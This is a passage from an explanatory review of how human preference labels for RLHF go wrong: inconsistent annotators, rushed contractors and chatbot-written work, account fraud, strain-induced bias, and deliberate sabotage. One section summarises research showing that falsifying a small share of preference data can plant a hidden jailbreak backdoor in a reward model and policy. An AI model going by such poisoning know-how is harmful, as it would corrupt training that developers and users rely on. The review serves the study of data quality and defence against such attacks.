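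Ghafouri and colleagues used their own judgement to sort cases into the four kinds, and they say other researchers might sort borderline cases differently. They classified a case as a non-attitude largely when they could think of no reason to prefer a higher or lower score. All 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content ended up in this group. They take this as support for their categories, but it is partly a result of their method, because they used the type of content to help classify cases.

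The results also concern ratings of single answers, not choices between two. An annotator who becomes stricter over time may lower every score by 20 points and still prefer the same answer in every pair. Someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still easily choose it over a rude reply.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether inconsistency changes the combined labels. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

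inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1, so their ratings were not simply random. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and average harm ratings was −0.65. The researchers also simulated votes by five annotators, labelling each prompt by the majority of harmful or harmless judgements instead of by whether the average rating was above or below 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

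The 18.6% figure is easy to misread because the paper's discussion describes the step as removing only the most inconsistent annotators, while the simulation excluded everyone above the median for inconsistency. An appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent annotators voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

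How much of the scale an annotator uses can also affect how consistent they appear. An annotator who rates everything between 90 and 100 can never fail the 15-point test, however little attention they pay. The ratio largely corrects for this by dividing by the annotator's own variance. If the ratings within that narrow range are random, the ratio will be close to 1.

The ratio has a different weakness, because it compares ratings of different prompts. Suppose two annotators each rate five prompts about weapons and five about personal finance. The first gives 100 to every weapons prompt and 20 to every finance prompt, so their ratio is 0 for both themes. The second gives 100 to the two weapons prompts that ask for building instructions, and 20 to the other three, which ask about the history of arms control, and to every finance prompt. Their ratio for weapons is about 1.7. The second annotator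 looks less consistent because they distinguished between prompts within the weapons theme.

This could produce at least part of the link between consistency and strictness. The flipped labels show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the stricter labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators this way would improve a reward model.

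### Whether inattention explains the results

Ghafouri and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the inconsistencies come from boredom or haste. The inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and they vary with wording and content, whereas random lapses should occur anywhere. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics also predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent people in advance.

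The reply makes it unlikely that inattention explains everything, but the paper gives no inconsistency rate for annotators who passed the checks. Attention checks catch people who aren't reading, but may miss someone who reads a greeting and gives it an arbitrary score because the task requires one. It is hard to tell whether such an annotator doesn't care or has no opinion. Inattention can also vary with content, since people may skim dull or technical prompts more than other prompts.

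Repeated items would provide better evidence, and they are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repetition can't detect every problem with a label, though. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, each would be self-consistent but they would still disagree with each other.

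## Careless labelling and work handed to chatbots

Annotators paid a fixed amount per item have a reason to cut corners, as Casper and colleagues noted. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but the employer may then set an expected time for each task.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the trade union Communications Workers of America, reports a survey of 160 US data workers. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for this time. Among workers with an expected time per task, more than half felt it was often too short to work accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union campaigns for these workers and did not check their labels, so the survey shows reasons they might rush but not how many did.

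Unpaid time is also common elsewhere. A 2022 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that platform workers in the Global South received no pay for about 34% of the time they spent on the platform. Time limits can also be tight. In 2023, some workers who checked answers from Google's chatbot Bard had as little as three minutes for each, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One of their tasks included a user's question, an answer, several target sentences and the sources for them.

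Unclear standards give people another reason to be careless. If the rules keep changing and often conflict, as a Project Lily reviewer complained, extra care takes time and may not earn a better evaluation. The work can also be dull. A contractor who lost a job training OpenAI's models because they used AI told Cox, "I felt no joy in the work".

### What satisficing leaves in the labels

Satisficing means settling for the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s, and survey researchers later used it to describe people who save effort when they answer questions.

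An annotator who satisfices might read only answer A, choosing it if it has no obvious flaw and choosing B otherwise. Suppose that 30% of answers have an obvious flaw. In 42% of pairs, only one answer is flawed, and the annotator gets all of these right after reading only A. In the other 58%, both answers are flawed or neither is, and the label depends only on which answer came first. Satisficing therefore does most of its harm in close comparisons, where both answers look acceptable and differ in a detail. These comparisons probably become more common as models improve.

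This annotator would choose the first answer 70% of the time. If the answers appear in random order, an attentive annotator has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the first answer in at least 70 of 100 pairs. Random order also limits the damage, because neither answer benefits on average. But if a new model's answers always appear first, the annotator's habit systematically favours the new model.

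Annotators who click at random don't leave this pattern, because their choices divide evenly between first and second, like an attentive annotator's. But they may work implausibly fast. Reading two 300-word answers at 250 words a minute takes almost two and a half minutes, so a choice made after ten seconds can't be based on a full reading. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, call unusually fast completion a robust sign of low effort. A slower time doesn't prove effort, since someone can open a task, do something else for three minutes and then click.

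### Reports from inside the industry

Scale AI, which supplies annotators to AI developers, ran a programme called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI systems. Sam Blum reported on it for the business magazine *Inc.* in 2025, using internal documents and interviews with former contractors. The programme was meant for specialists, and the work often required advanced degrees. But Landymore recounts in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

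Former contractors said many spammers got paid anyway, and some used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to come back after Scale caught them. A former manager said that nobody verified degrees, and that another team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Scale advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool intended to detect text from ChatGPT.

Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Here he disputed how much spam reached Google, but didn't deny that contributors submitted it. *Inc.* only raised the question of whether Google's data had been damaged, in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). Most of the spam the documents describe was written text, so it is weak evidence about careless choices between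 two answers.

Other files show that Scale sorted its contractors by how far it trusted them. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider found 85 of the company's project documents open to anyone with the link. Spreadsheets listed contractors' email addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating", and one file was titled "move all cheating taskers". Some documents also named contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned", so a "cheating" label is only an accusation.

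A developer may not know who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on Scale's Outlier platform. Outlier pays according to local wages, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn much more through an account registered in Europe or North America. Some workers buy such an account, while others do the work for its owner and split the pay.

The investigators joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members under a Spanish alias. A man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an Outlier account in the alias's name, using a residential proxy, a service that made him appear to be browsing from a Spanish home. The investigators stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. The man said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work. When the investigators tried to buy an account for $70, the seller demanded another $30, then another $50, and never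 handed over the account.

In another test, the investigators advertised for someone to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer with them. One said he already worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the earnings. Another offered a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

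When someone works on another person's account, the developer's records of the annotator's country, education and past accuracy describe the wrong person, even if the worker is skilled and careful. A worker who shares the pay with the account holder also earns less per task and so has more reason to hurry. If one person uses several accounts, their labels look like independent opinions, but agreement between the accounts measures only that person's consistency.

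Cox reported in September 2026 that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

The contractors who review others' work look for repeated words, very fast completion, and punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many dashes. According to an internal document, they should judge the overall pattern instead of relying on a single clue. The same document bars them from using AI detection tools, which are described there as unreliable, and from explaining their suspicions, because contractors could then hide their AI use more easily. Reviewers can't use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation.

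Most of these clues depend on written work, such as the critiques in Project Lily. A contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on its choice leaves no wording to examine. Clicking without reading is also hard to detect. One contractor admitted to Cox that they sometimes gave the work "zero attention" and chose at random, and that they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose.

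Journalists and leaked files can establish that these practices exist, how people carry them out and what companies do about them, but they can't provide an error rate. Nobody can convert "tons" of people in a group of thousands into a percentage, and the numbers of accounts for sale and dismissals don't show how many bad labels entered training. Dismissals are especially hard to interpret because a company that checks more carefully may dismiss more people even if its contractors cheat less.

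### Measured use of chatbots

Researchers have measured chatbot use mainly in writing tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 per summary and expected each summary to take about four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who used ChatGPT to finish in one minute would earn $60 an hour.

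Standard detection tools worked badly on this task. GPTZero, for example, detected only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on ChatGPT summaries and on summaries people had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. The classifier was 99% accurate on test examples.

The researchers then applied the classifier to 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It classed 21 (46%) as machine-written when they required a probability of at least 50%, and 15 (33%) when they required 98%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31% to 61% for the first estimate and 20% to 45% for the second. Keystroke records supported the classifier. They showed that workers had written five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier classed all five as human.

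The researchers had chosen a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the rate should be lower on tasks where workers gain less from using one. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, found similar use on another platform, Prolific. It estimated that about a third of 168 workers there used a language model for the same task in July 2023.

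They then divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task. They asked some workers directly not to use language models and gave others only a hint. They made copying harder for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. Estimated language model use was 27.6% with no precautions, 15.9% with a direct request and an image, and 15.8% with a direct request and copying disabled. A hint alone made no significant difference.

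Asking workers afterwards missed most of the chatbot use. A strict test that looked for impossibly fast work and text left over from the ChatGPT website caught 31 workers, but only 11 of them admitted using a chatbot. The hurdles meant to prevent chatbot use have probably become weaker since 2023, when the researchers already noted that new tools could read images and work without copying and pasting.

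The machine-written summaries were more alike than the human ones (average similarity of 45.6% compared with 27.1%). They were also better by one measure, keeping 40.1% of the essential keywords compared with 31.2% for the human summaries. Requiring people to work unaided can therefore lower the quality of individual responses. But a better-written response is of little use in preference data if the purpose is to learn what a person thinks.

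Later evidence is broader but less direct. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers, 44 had seen language model use in their data. This rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies. These are shares of researchers, not of workers, and people worried about the problem were more likely to answer the survey. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI for part of the survey itself.

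None of these figures applies directly to preference labels. Velutharambath and colleagues say little is known about how workers' use of language models varies between platforms and types of task. A choice between two short answers takes one click, so asking a chatbot would hardly save time. The temptation is greater with long research reports or pieces of code, since a careful comparison can take many minutes. Some projects, such as Project Lily, require a written critique with each rating, which contractors could also hand to a chatbot.

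### Why a chatbot's label differs from a coin flip

Annotators who click at random often disagree, while those who consult the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and attentive annotators independently choose it 80% of the time. Half the annotators then stop reading and either click at random or copy a single chatbot, which is right on 70% of pairs and always makes the same choice on a given pair.

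| Annotators | Labels that are right | Two annotators agree | Majority of 101 annotators is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attentive | 80% | 68% | Almost always |
| Half click at random | 65% | about 55% | Almost always |
| Half copy the chatbot | 75% | 73% | About 70% |

Copying the chatbot's choices does less harm to the average label than clicking at random, but collecting more labels doesn't correct the errors it causes. On pairs the chatbot gets wrong, the copied votes make up about half the total, so a few honest mistakes by other annotators produce a wrong majority. Copying also raises agreement above what it would be if everyone had paid attention, so a manager who judged annotators by agreement would prefer the group with the chatbot users.

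Real chatbots are slightly less consistent than the one in this example. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven models labelled offensive language and hate speech under several versions of the instructions. Six had an average kappa above 0.79 between repeated runs with the same instructions. The median kappa was 0.76 between different versions of the instructions, but 0.54 between the models and the majority of human annotators. Annotators who all used one of these models could therefore agree closely with each other and much less with people who did the work themselves. However, labelling hate speech is a different task from choosing between answers, and annotators who used different chatbots would agree less.

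The labels alone may not reveal that a chatbot produced them. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could pass as one member of a group of human annotators. Statistically, it could for film ratings but not for judgements of political claims. Many choices between answers in preference data are, like film ratings, matters of taste, so chatbot labels may be hard to detect there too.

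Annotators can also be influenced by a chatbot without handing over the whole task. In an experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 labels, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave some crowd workers a language model's suggested labels for subjective questions. The workers were no faster with the suggestions, but they adopted them so often that the mix of labels changed significantly. Language models tested against these labels scored significantly higher. A developer whose annotators secretly consult a chatbot could be misled in the same way, because both the training labels and the test labels would lean towards the chatbot's answers.

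Model-made labels aren't always worse than human ones, and developers use many of them deliberately. A chatbot may well be more accurate than a hurried annotator on questions with checkable answers. But developers who use a model openly know which model made the labels and can compare them with human judgements. When annotators secretly use a chatbot, developers can't make that comparison, and they pay human rates for labels they could have produced more cheaply.

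### Whether distress shifts preferences

Even annotators who read every word may judge differently under strain. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that stressful working conditions and distressing material push many annotators' preferences in the same direction. They call a lasting change of this kind a rater state shift, where the rater's state includes mood, attention and the ability to regulate emotions. They say they have no direct evidence that such a shift has happened to annotators who compare answers. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling.

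They suggest that distressed annotators come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. The effect on the combined labels would be:

observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the chance that an annotator who is not under strain chooses the validating answer, f is the share of labels given under strain, and δ is how much strain changes that chance. If p₀ is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall chance rises to 53%. A reward model that fitted this 53% rate exactly would score the validating answer about 0.12 higher than the other answer. The effect on one pair is small, but it could recur across every emotional conversation in the data.

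Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. Suppose 1,000 annotators give one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels in the same group. Their labels would provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent ones. All these values are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among annotators in RLHF, and the real shift could be zero.

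Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Annotators increasingly prefer unconditional validation as their exposure to distressing content accumulates.
- Models show this style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and become similar on neutral ones.
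- Affected models give distressed users much more validation than advice or referrals.
- On ambiguous safety prompts, such as possible suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a standard refusal.

Only the prediction about exposure concerns annotators' choices directly, and testing it requires private company data. The other predictions concern the behaviour of trained models, which has many possible causes. For example, a company might want its chatbot to sound warm with distressed users, or it might instruct annotators in its guidelines to reward sympathy.

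The pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose can't settle the matter either. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, on 200 prompts to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style work. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons generated for Tulu 3's preference training, so even a clear change in style after that stage would not show that human distress caused it.

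Even in company data, validating choices could become more common over time without any individual annotator changing, because annotators who dislike emotional conversations may quit sooner. A better test would show the same people equivalent pairs before and after a shift of distressing material, and compare them with a group who spent the shift on neutral prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies of neutral and stressful conditions, and note that these would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

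## Deliberately false labels

A contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted to Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the models' training. They doubted that it made much difference, because "hundreds of other people" were rating answers too.

An annotator may give adversarial labels to sabotage the model, or to plant a hidden behaviour that the model shows only in circumstances the annotator has chosen. An annotator who does not want to harm the model may also exaggerate a sincere opinion to pull the model towards it. The incentive to exaggerate depends on how the developer combines the labels, so a different method of aggregation may remove it, but would not stop a saboteur.

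### One annotator among thousands

The contractor's doubt is easy to check for a typical prompt. Take a pair with a score gap of 1, on which honest annotators choose the better answer 73.1% of the time. A saboteur who reverses every choice picks it 26.9% of the time. If everyone labels the same number of similar pairs, the results are:

| Saboteurs | Share of labels from saboteurs | Labels for the better answer |
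|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 73.1% |
| 1 of 10,000 annotators | 0.01% | 73.1% |
| 1 of 300 annotators | 0.3% | 73.0% |
| 500 of 10,000 annotators | 5% | 70.8% |
| 1 of the 4 who cover a rare topic | 25% | 61.6% |
| The only one who covers a rare topic | 100% | 26.9% |

In a pool of 10,000 annotators, one saboteur lowers the better answer's share by about 0.005 percentage points, too little for any developer to notice. The effect is still tiny in a pool of a few hundred. A coordinated group of 500 in the larger pool lowers the share more, but the better answer still wins comfortably. One person who controls many accounts would have the same effect as a group.

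A single saboteur has more influence on a rare topic. If only four annotators in the pool can judge answers about Icelandic tax law and one is a saboteur, that person supplies a quarter of the labels on the subject. A saboteur who is the only annotator on the subject reverses the ranking. The table somewhat overstates the danger, because a reward model also learns from related subjects, where honest annotators may have rewarded the same good qualities.

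Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that falsifying 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a reward model, but that about 5% was generally needed for the policy trained with that model to learn the behaviour. They simulated the false labels in a public dataset. If 10,000 annotators each labelled the same number of examples, 5% would be all the labels from 500 of them.

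### Trolls among a chatbot's users

People who rate a free public chatbot risk very little by lying, whereas contractors risk losing their pay. Some users also enjoy provoking the chatbot. Meta launched one such chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022 and let users click thumbs up or thumbs down on its messages.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how a model could learn from the public when some users are trolls. It is an early study with real users, but its false labels were simulated. The researchers took messages that crowd workers had already marked as safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each imaginary user. Half of these users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A small classifier trained on 200 of these messages had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when every user was honest. The error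 rate was 16% when the trolls gave random labels instead of reversed ones.

The best filter reduced the classifier's error rate from 31% to 12%. It removed users whose labels often disagreed with the predictions of models trained on the rest of the data, then removed suspicious labels from the remaining users. Removing exactly the trolls' false labels would still have left an error rate of 8%, because the classifier would have had less data to learn from. But no filter helped against trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. In that case, the error rate was 21% without a filter and between 21% and 38% with one.

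The real BlenderBot 3 data in this study consisted of 527 user messages without ratings. Ju and colleagues tested whether their methods could find troll-like messages, and a method that considered all of a user's messages worked better than one that judged each message separately. Crowd workers rated 31% of users' messages as poor, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. However, people who type abusive messages don't necessarily give false ratings.

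A follow-up examined the ratings themselves. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, had 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from BlenderBot 3 users. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which applied to about 60,000 of 228,000 conversations. Crowd workers then judged a sample of the chatbot's messages without relying on the users' ratings:

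| What users did with the chatbot's message | Crowd workers called it good: ordinary conversations | Crowd workers called it good: adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Gave no rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked it as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Marked it as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked it as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

In adversarial conversations, the messages users liked were slightly better than those they left unrated, and the messages they disliked were much worse. If most of these users had been reversing their ratings, the liked messages would have been worse than the unrated ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of this feedback may be genuine even when the conversation is hostile. Averages like these could still hide a minority of users who lied.

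The researchers also trained reward models on the clicks. Removing users whose ratings often disagreed with a model's predictions raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Some of this gain may come from removing careless users rather than trolls, because the filter doesn't distinguish between them. A reward model trained on only 22,928 ratings from crowd workers reached 88.8%. Crowd workers had also labelled the test examples, so this comparison favours the model trained on their ratings.

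Later papers also give reasons for caution about users' labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting preferences from unvetted users, based on known differences in performance between models. *LLM Hypnosis* found in experiments that a single ordinary user's upvotes and downvotes could lastingly change a model trained on them, so a user's share of the feedback is a poor guide to their possible influence on the model.

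Some users have a commercial reason to lie. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by users' choices between two answers, and a high rank is good publicity. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that someone who votes selectively for or against one model can significantly change the order of the best models. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena on defences and recommend measures such as authenticating voters and limiting how often they can vote. Rankings of closely matched models are also sensitive to careless votes. In a simulation in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two of three models by five places. These results concern rankings, but companies that train on public votes would also train on the false ones.

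Neither these studies nor Cox's reporting identifies a deployed model that hostile annotators damaged. The best-known failure caused by hostile users, that of Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016, involved abusive messages rather than preference labels. Outsiders would find it hard to trace damage from false labels because companies rarely publish their preference data.

### Exaggerating to win

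*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators start labelling strategically once they understand how a developer combines their labels. It cites Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that ordinary RLHF can act like a Borda count, a voting system in which an answer earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another.

Suppose five annotators compare three answers. Three of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to A, and all five think C is terrible. The two who prefer B can make it win by pretending that A is even worse than C:

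| Answer | Points if everyone is honest | Points if the two misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The same strategy works on a reward model. If every pair gets the same number of labels, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by how many comparisons they win, so B would get the highest score. The two annotators told the truth about A and B and lied only about A and C, where they had no real doubt about which was better.

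Annotators can also shift an average by exaggerating. Imagine that a developer asks five annotators how cautious a model should be with medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their honest answers are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, so the mean and the median (the middle value) are both 50. If the annotator who wants 60 says 100 instead, the mean rises to 58, close to what they wanted, but the median stays at 50.

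No single false answer could move this median below 40 or above 60, and no annotator would benefit from giving one. The annotator who wants 60, for example, could change the median only by answering below 50, which would move it further from 60. The median's weakness is that it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If the most cautious annotator had seen patients die after bad advice and therefore wanted 100, the median would still be 50.

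An annotator who only chooses between two answers can also exaggerate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone with a half-point preference for gentle answers picks the gentle one 62% of the time. If they pick it 95% of the time instead, they imitate someone with a three-point preference. They might do this by choosing the gentle answer even when the blunt one is more accurate and they privately prefer it.

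Contractors on large projects have little reason to strategically misreport their preferences. They are supposed to apply the company's guidelines rather than their own opinions, they may not know how the company combines the labels, and one person among thousands can expect to change almost nothing. Strategic misreporting seems more likely in a small panel of experts, or among users who organise around a political issue.

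### Removing the reason to lie

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether a developer can make honesty every annotator's best choice. In their setup, each annotator labels a fixed set of pairs and cares about how good the final policy is by their own standards. A training method is strategyproof if, whatever labels the others give:

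expected benefit to an annotator from honest labels ≥ expected benefit to that annotator from false labels

The condition must hold for every annotator and every way of lying. The developer aims to maximise social welfare, which here means the average benefit across annotators.

Existing methods fail this test, and the paper proves it with a small example. One annotator cares only about a first quality, such as accuracy, and another only about a second, such as kindness. The model can give either of two answers:

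| Answer | Benefit to the first annotator | Benefit to the second annotator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest labels, a method that maximises total benefit chooses answer A. The first annotator then pretends to dislike kindness as much as they like accuracy. A now appears to be worth nothing to them, so its apparent total falls to 0.50 and B wins with 0.75. The lie raises the first annotator's real benefit from 0.50 to 0.75 and lowers the group's total from 1.00 to 0.75.

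Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic annotator can make the policy from one such method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the annotator claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, including the annotator. This case is artificial, but it means that the contractor's assumption that hundreds of honest colleagues provide protection is not guaranteed to hold in general.

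Their main theorem is that any strategyproof method, meaning one that rules out such manipulation, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible welfare when there are k annotators. With ten annotators, that is a tenth. Collecting more labels doesn't raise this limit, because it applies even if the developer knows everyone's reported preferences perfectly.

The proof treats training as an election. A classic result by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite implies that a strategyproof voting rule must always either follow one particular voter or choose between the same two options. Following one annotator may produce a policy that is worthless to everyone else, and if the method considers only two options, both may be worthless to everybody. Ten annotators who mostly agree would lose far less than nine-tenths of the benefit by following one of them, so the theorem doesn't imply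 that a strategyproof method would usually lose that much.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by adding an assumption: the policy can change each feature of its answers independently. The example with accuracy and kindness breaks this assumption, because the only way to get more accuracy was to give up kindness. Where the assumption holds, their method works in three steps:

1. Estimate separately how much each annotator values each feature, with a margin of error.
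2. Take the median value for each feature.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable values within the margins of error.

This method is only approximately strategyproof, since errors in the estimates can shift the median and leave annotators a small incentive to lie. The most an annotator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per annotator, so quadrupling the labels roughly halves it. This maximum gain also depends on how well the annotator's pairs cover the answers that the policy might give.

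If all k annotators are honest and each gives n labels, the loss in welfare is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out constants and smaller factors. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and the second from errors in estimating each person's preferences. Going from 10 to 40 annotators halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each annotator gives 16 times as many labels. The first term is valid only if the median approaches the average in a large group, which it doesn't if a minority feels much more strongly than everyone else.

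These results are theorems about simplified annotators whose preferences are weighted sums of known features. They don't show how many labels a real project would need, or whether its annotators would lie. Other researchers have proposed payments that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

However, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary RLHF on everyone's pooled labels becomes strategyproof if annotators always choose the answer they prefer, with no randomness. On average, the trained model then benefits or harms each person as much as a system that draws an annotator at random for every question and follows that person's choice. A false label changes this system's choice only when it draws the liar, who then gets the answer they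 like less. Annotators also can't exaggerate a preference, because they already choose the answer they prefer every time.

The proof assumes that users ask the same mix of questions that annotators saw, and that the model gives each answer with the probability implied by its score. But developers usually train the model towards the highest-scoring answers, so an annotator could still benefit from a few false labels that change which answer scores highest, as in the Borda example.

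However, following a random annotator can produce much less total value than choosing the best answer. Suppose answer A is worth 1 point to each of nine people and nothing to a tenth, while B is worth 100 points to the tenth and nothing to the others. B is better in total, by 100 points to 9, but the system chooses A nine times out of ten and delivers an average of about 18 points. The shortfall can grow without limit as the minority becomes more extreme, as Wojtowicz and colleagues prove for this kind of system in general.

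The loss was limited in the four sets of real choices the researchers examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models (2,387 annotators). In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things but differed in how strongly they wanted them. In the other two sets, they disagreed more about what they wanted, and some of the language model annotators would have done worse than under a model that chose at random. The researchers calculated these outcomes from preferences fitted to the recorded choices, using only 15 features for the language model answers. They did not test whether anyone would misreport to get a better result.

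## Answers that annotators overrate: long, confident, familiar and flattering

Honest annotators who read every word can still choose the worse answer. Checking whether an answer is true takes effort, but anyone can quickly tell that it is long, sounds confident or agrees with the user. If most annotators treat these features as signs of quality, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a preference counts as a bias

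People may simply want longer or warmer answers, in which case the label is correct. Advice to cool cooked rice quickly makes an answer longer and more useful, and someone who has just lost a job may want sympathy before a list of vacancies. A study has to deal with several innocent explanations before it can call a preference a bias:

- Long or confident answers may also be better in other ways. The study should vary one feature and keep the rest of the answer the same, or at least adjust for the differences.
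- Approval can't be the only measure of quality. The study needs a separate standard, such as whether the answer is correct.
- There is nothing wrong with agreeing with a user who is right, so a study of flattery must establish whether the user was right.
- Some questions have no correct answer. There, the study should find out whether people still prefer the same answer after they have thought about it or acted on it.

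### Length and layout

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models on three sets of preference data and measured how much of the improvement came from longer answers. They grouped answers by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and compared the reward model's scores before and after training within each group.

| Data | Source of the labels | Average length before and after training | Share of the score gain that remained at equal length |
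|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Annotators | 100 and 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | Users' upvotes | 203 and 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | Generated automatically | 59 and 94 tokens | 27% |

On WebGPT, the only dataset labelled by annotators, 98% of the gain came from writing longer answers. The exact figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a second run that kept the model closer to its starting point, longer answers still accounted for about 85% of the gain.

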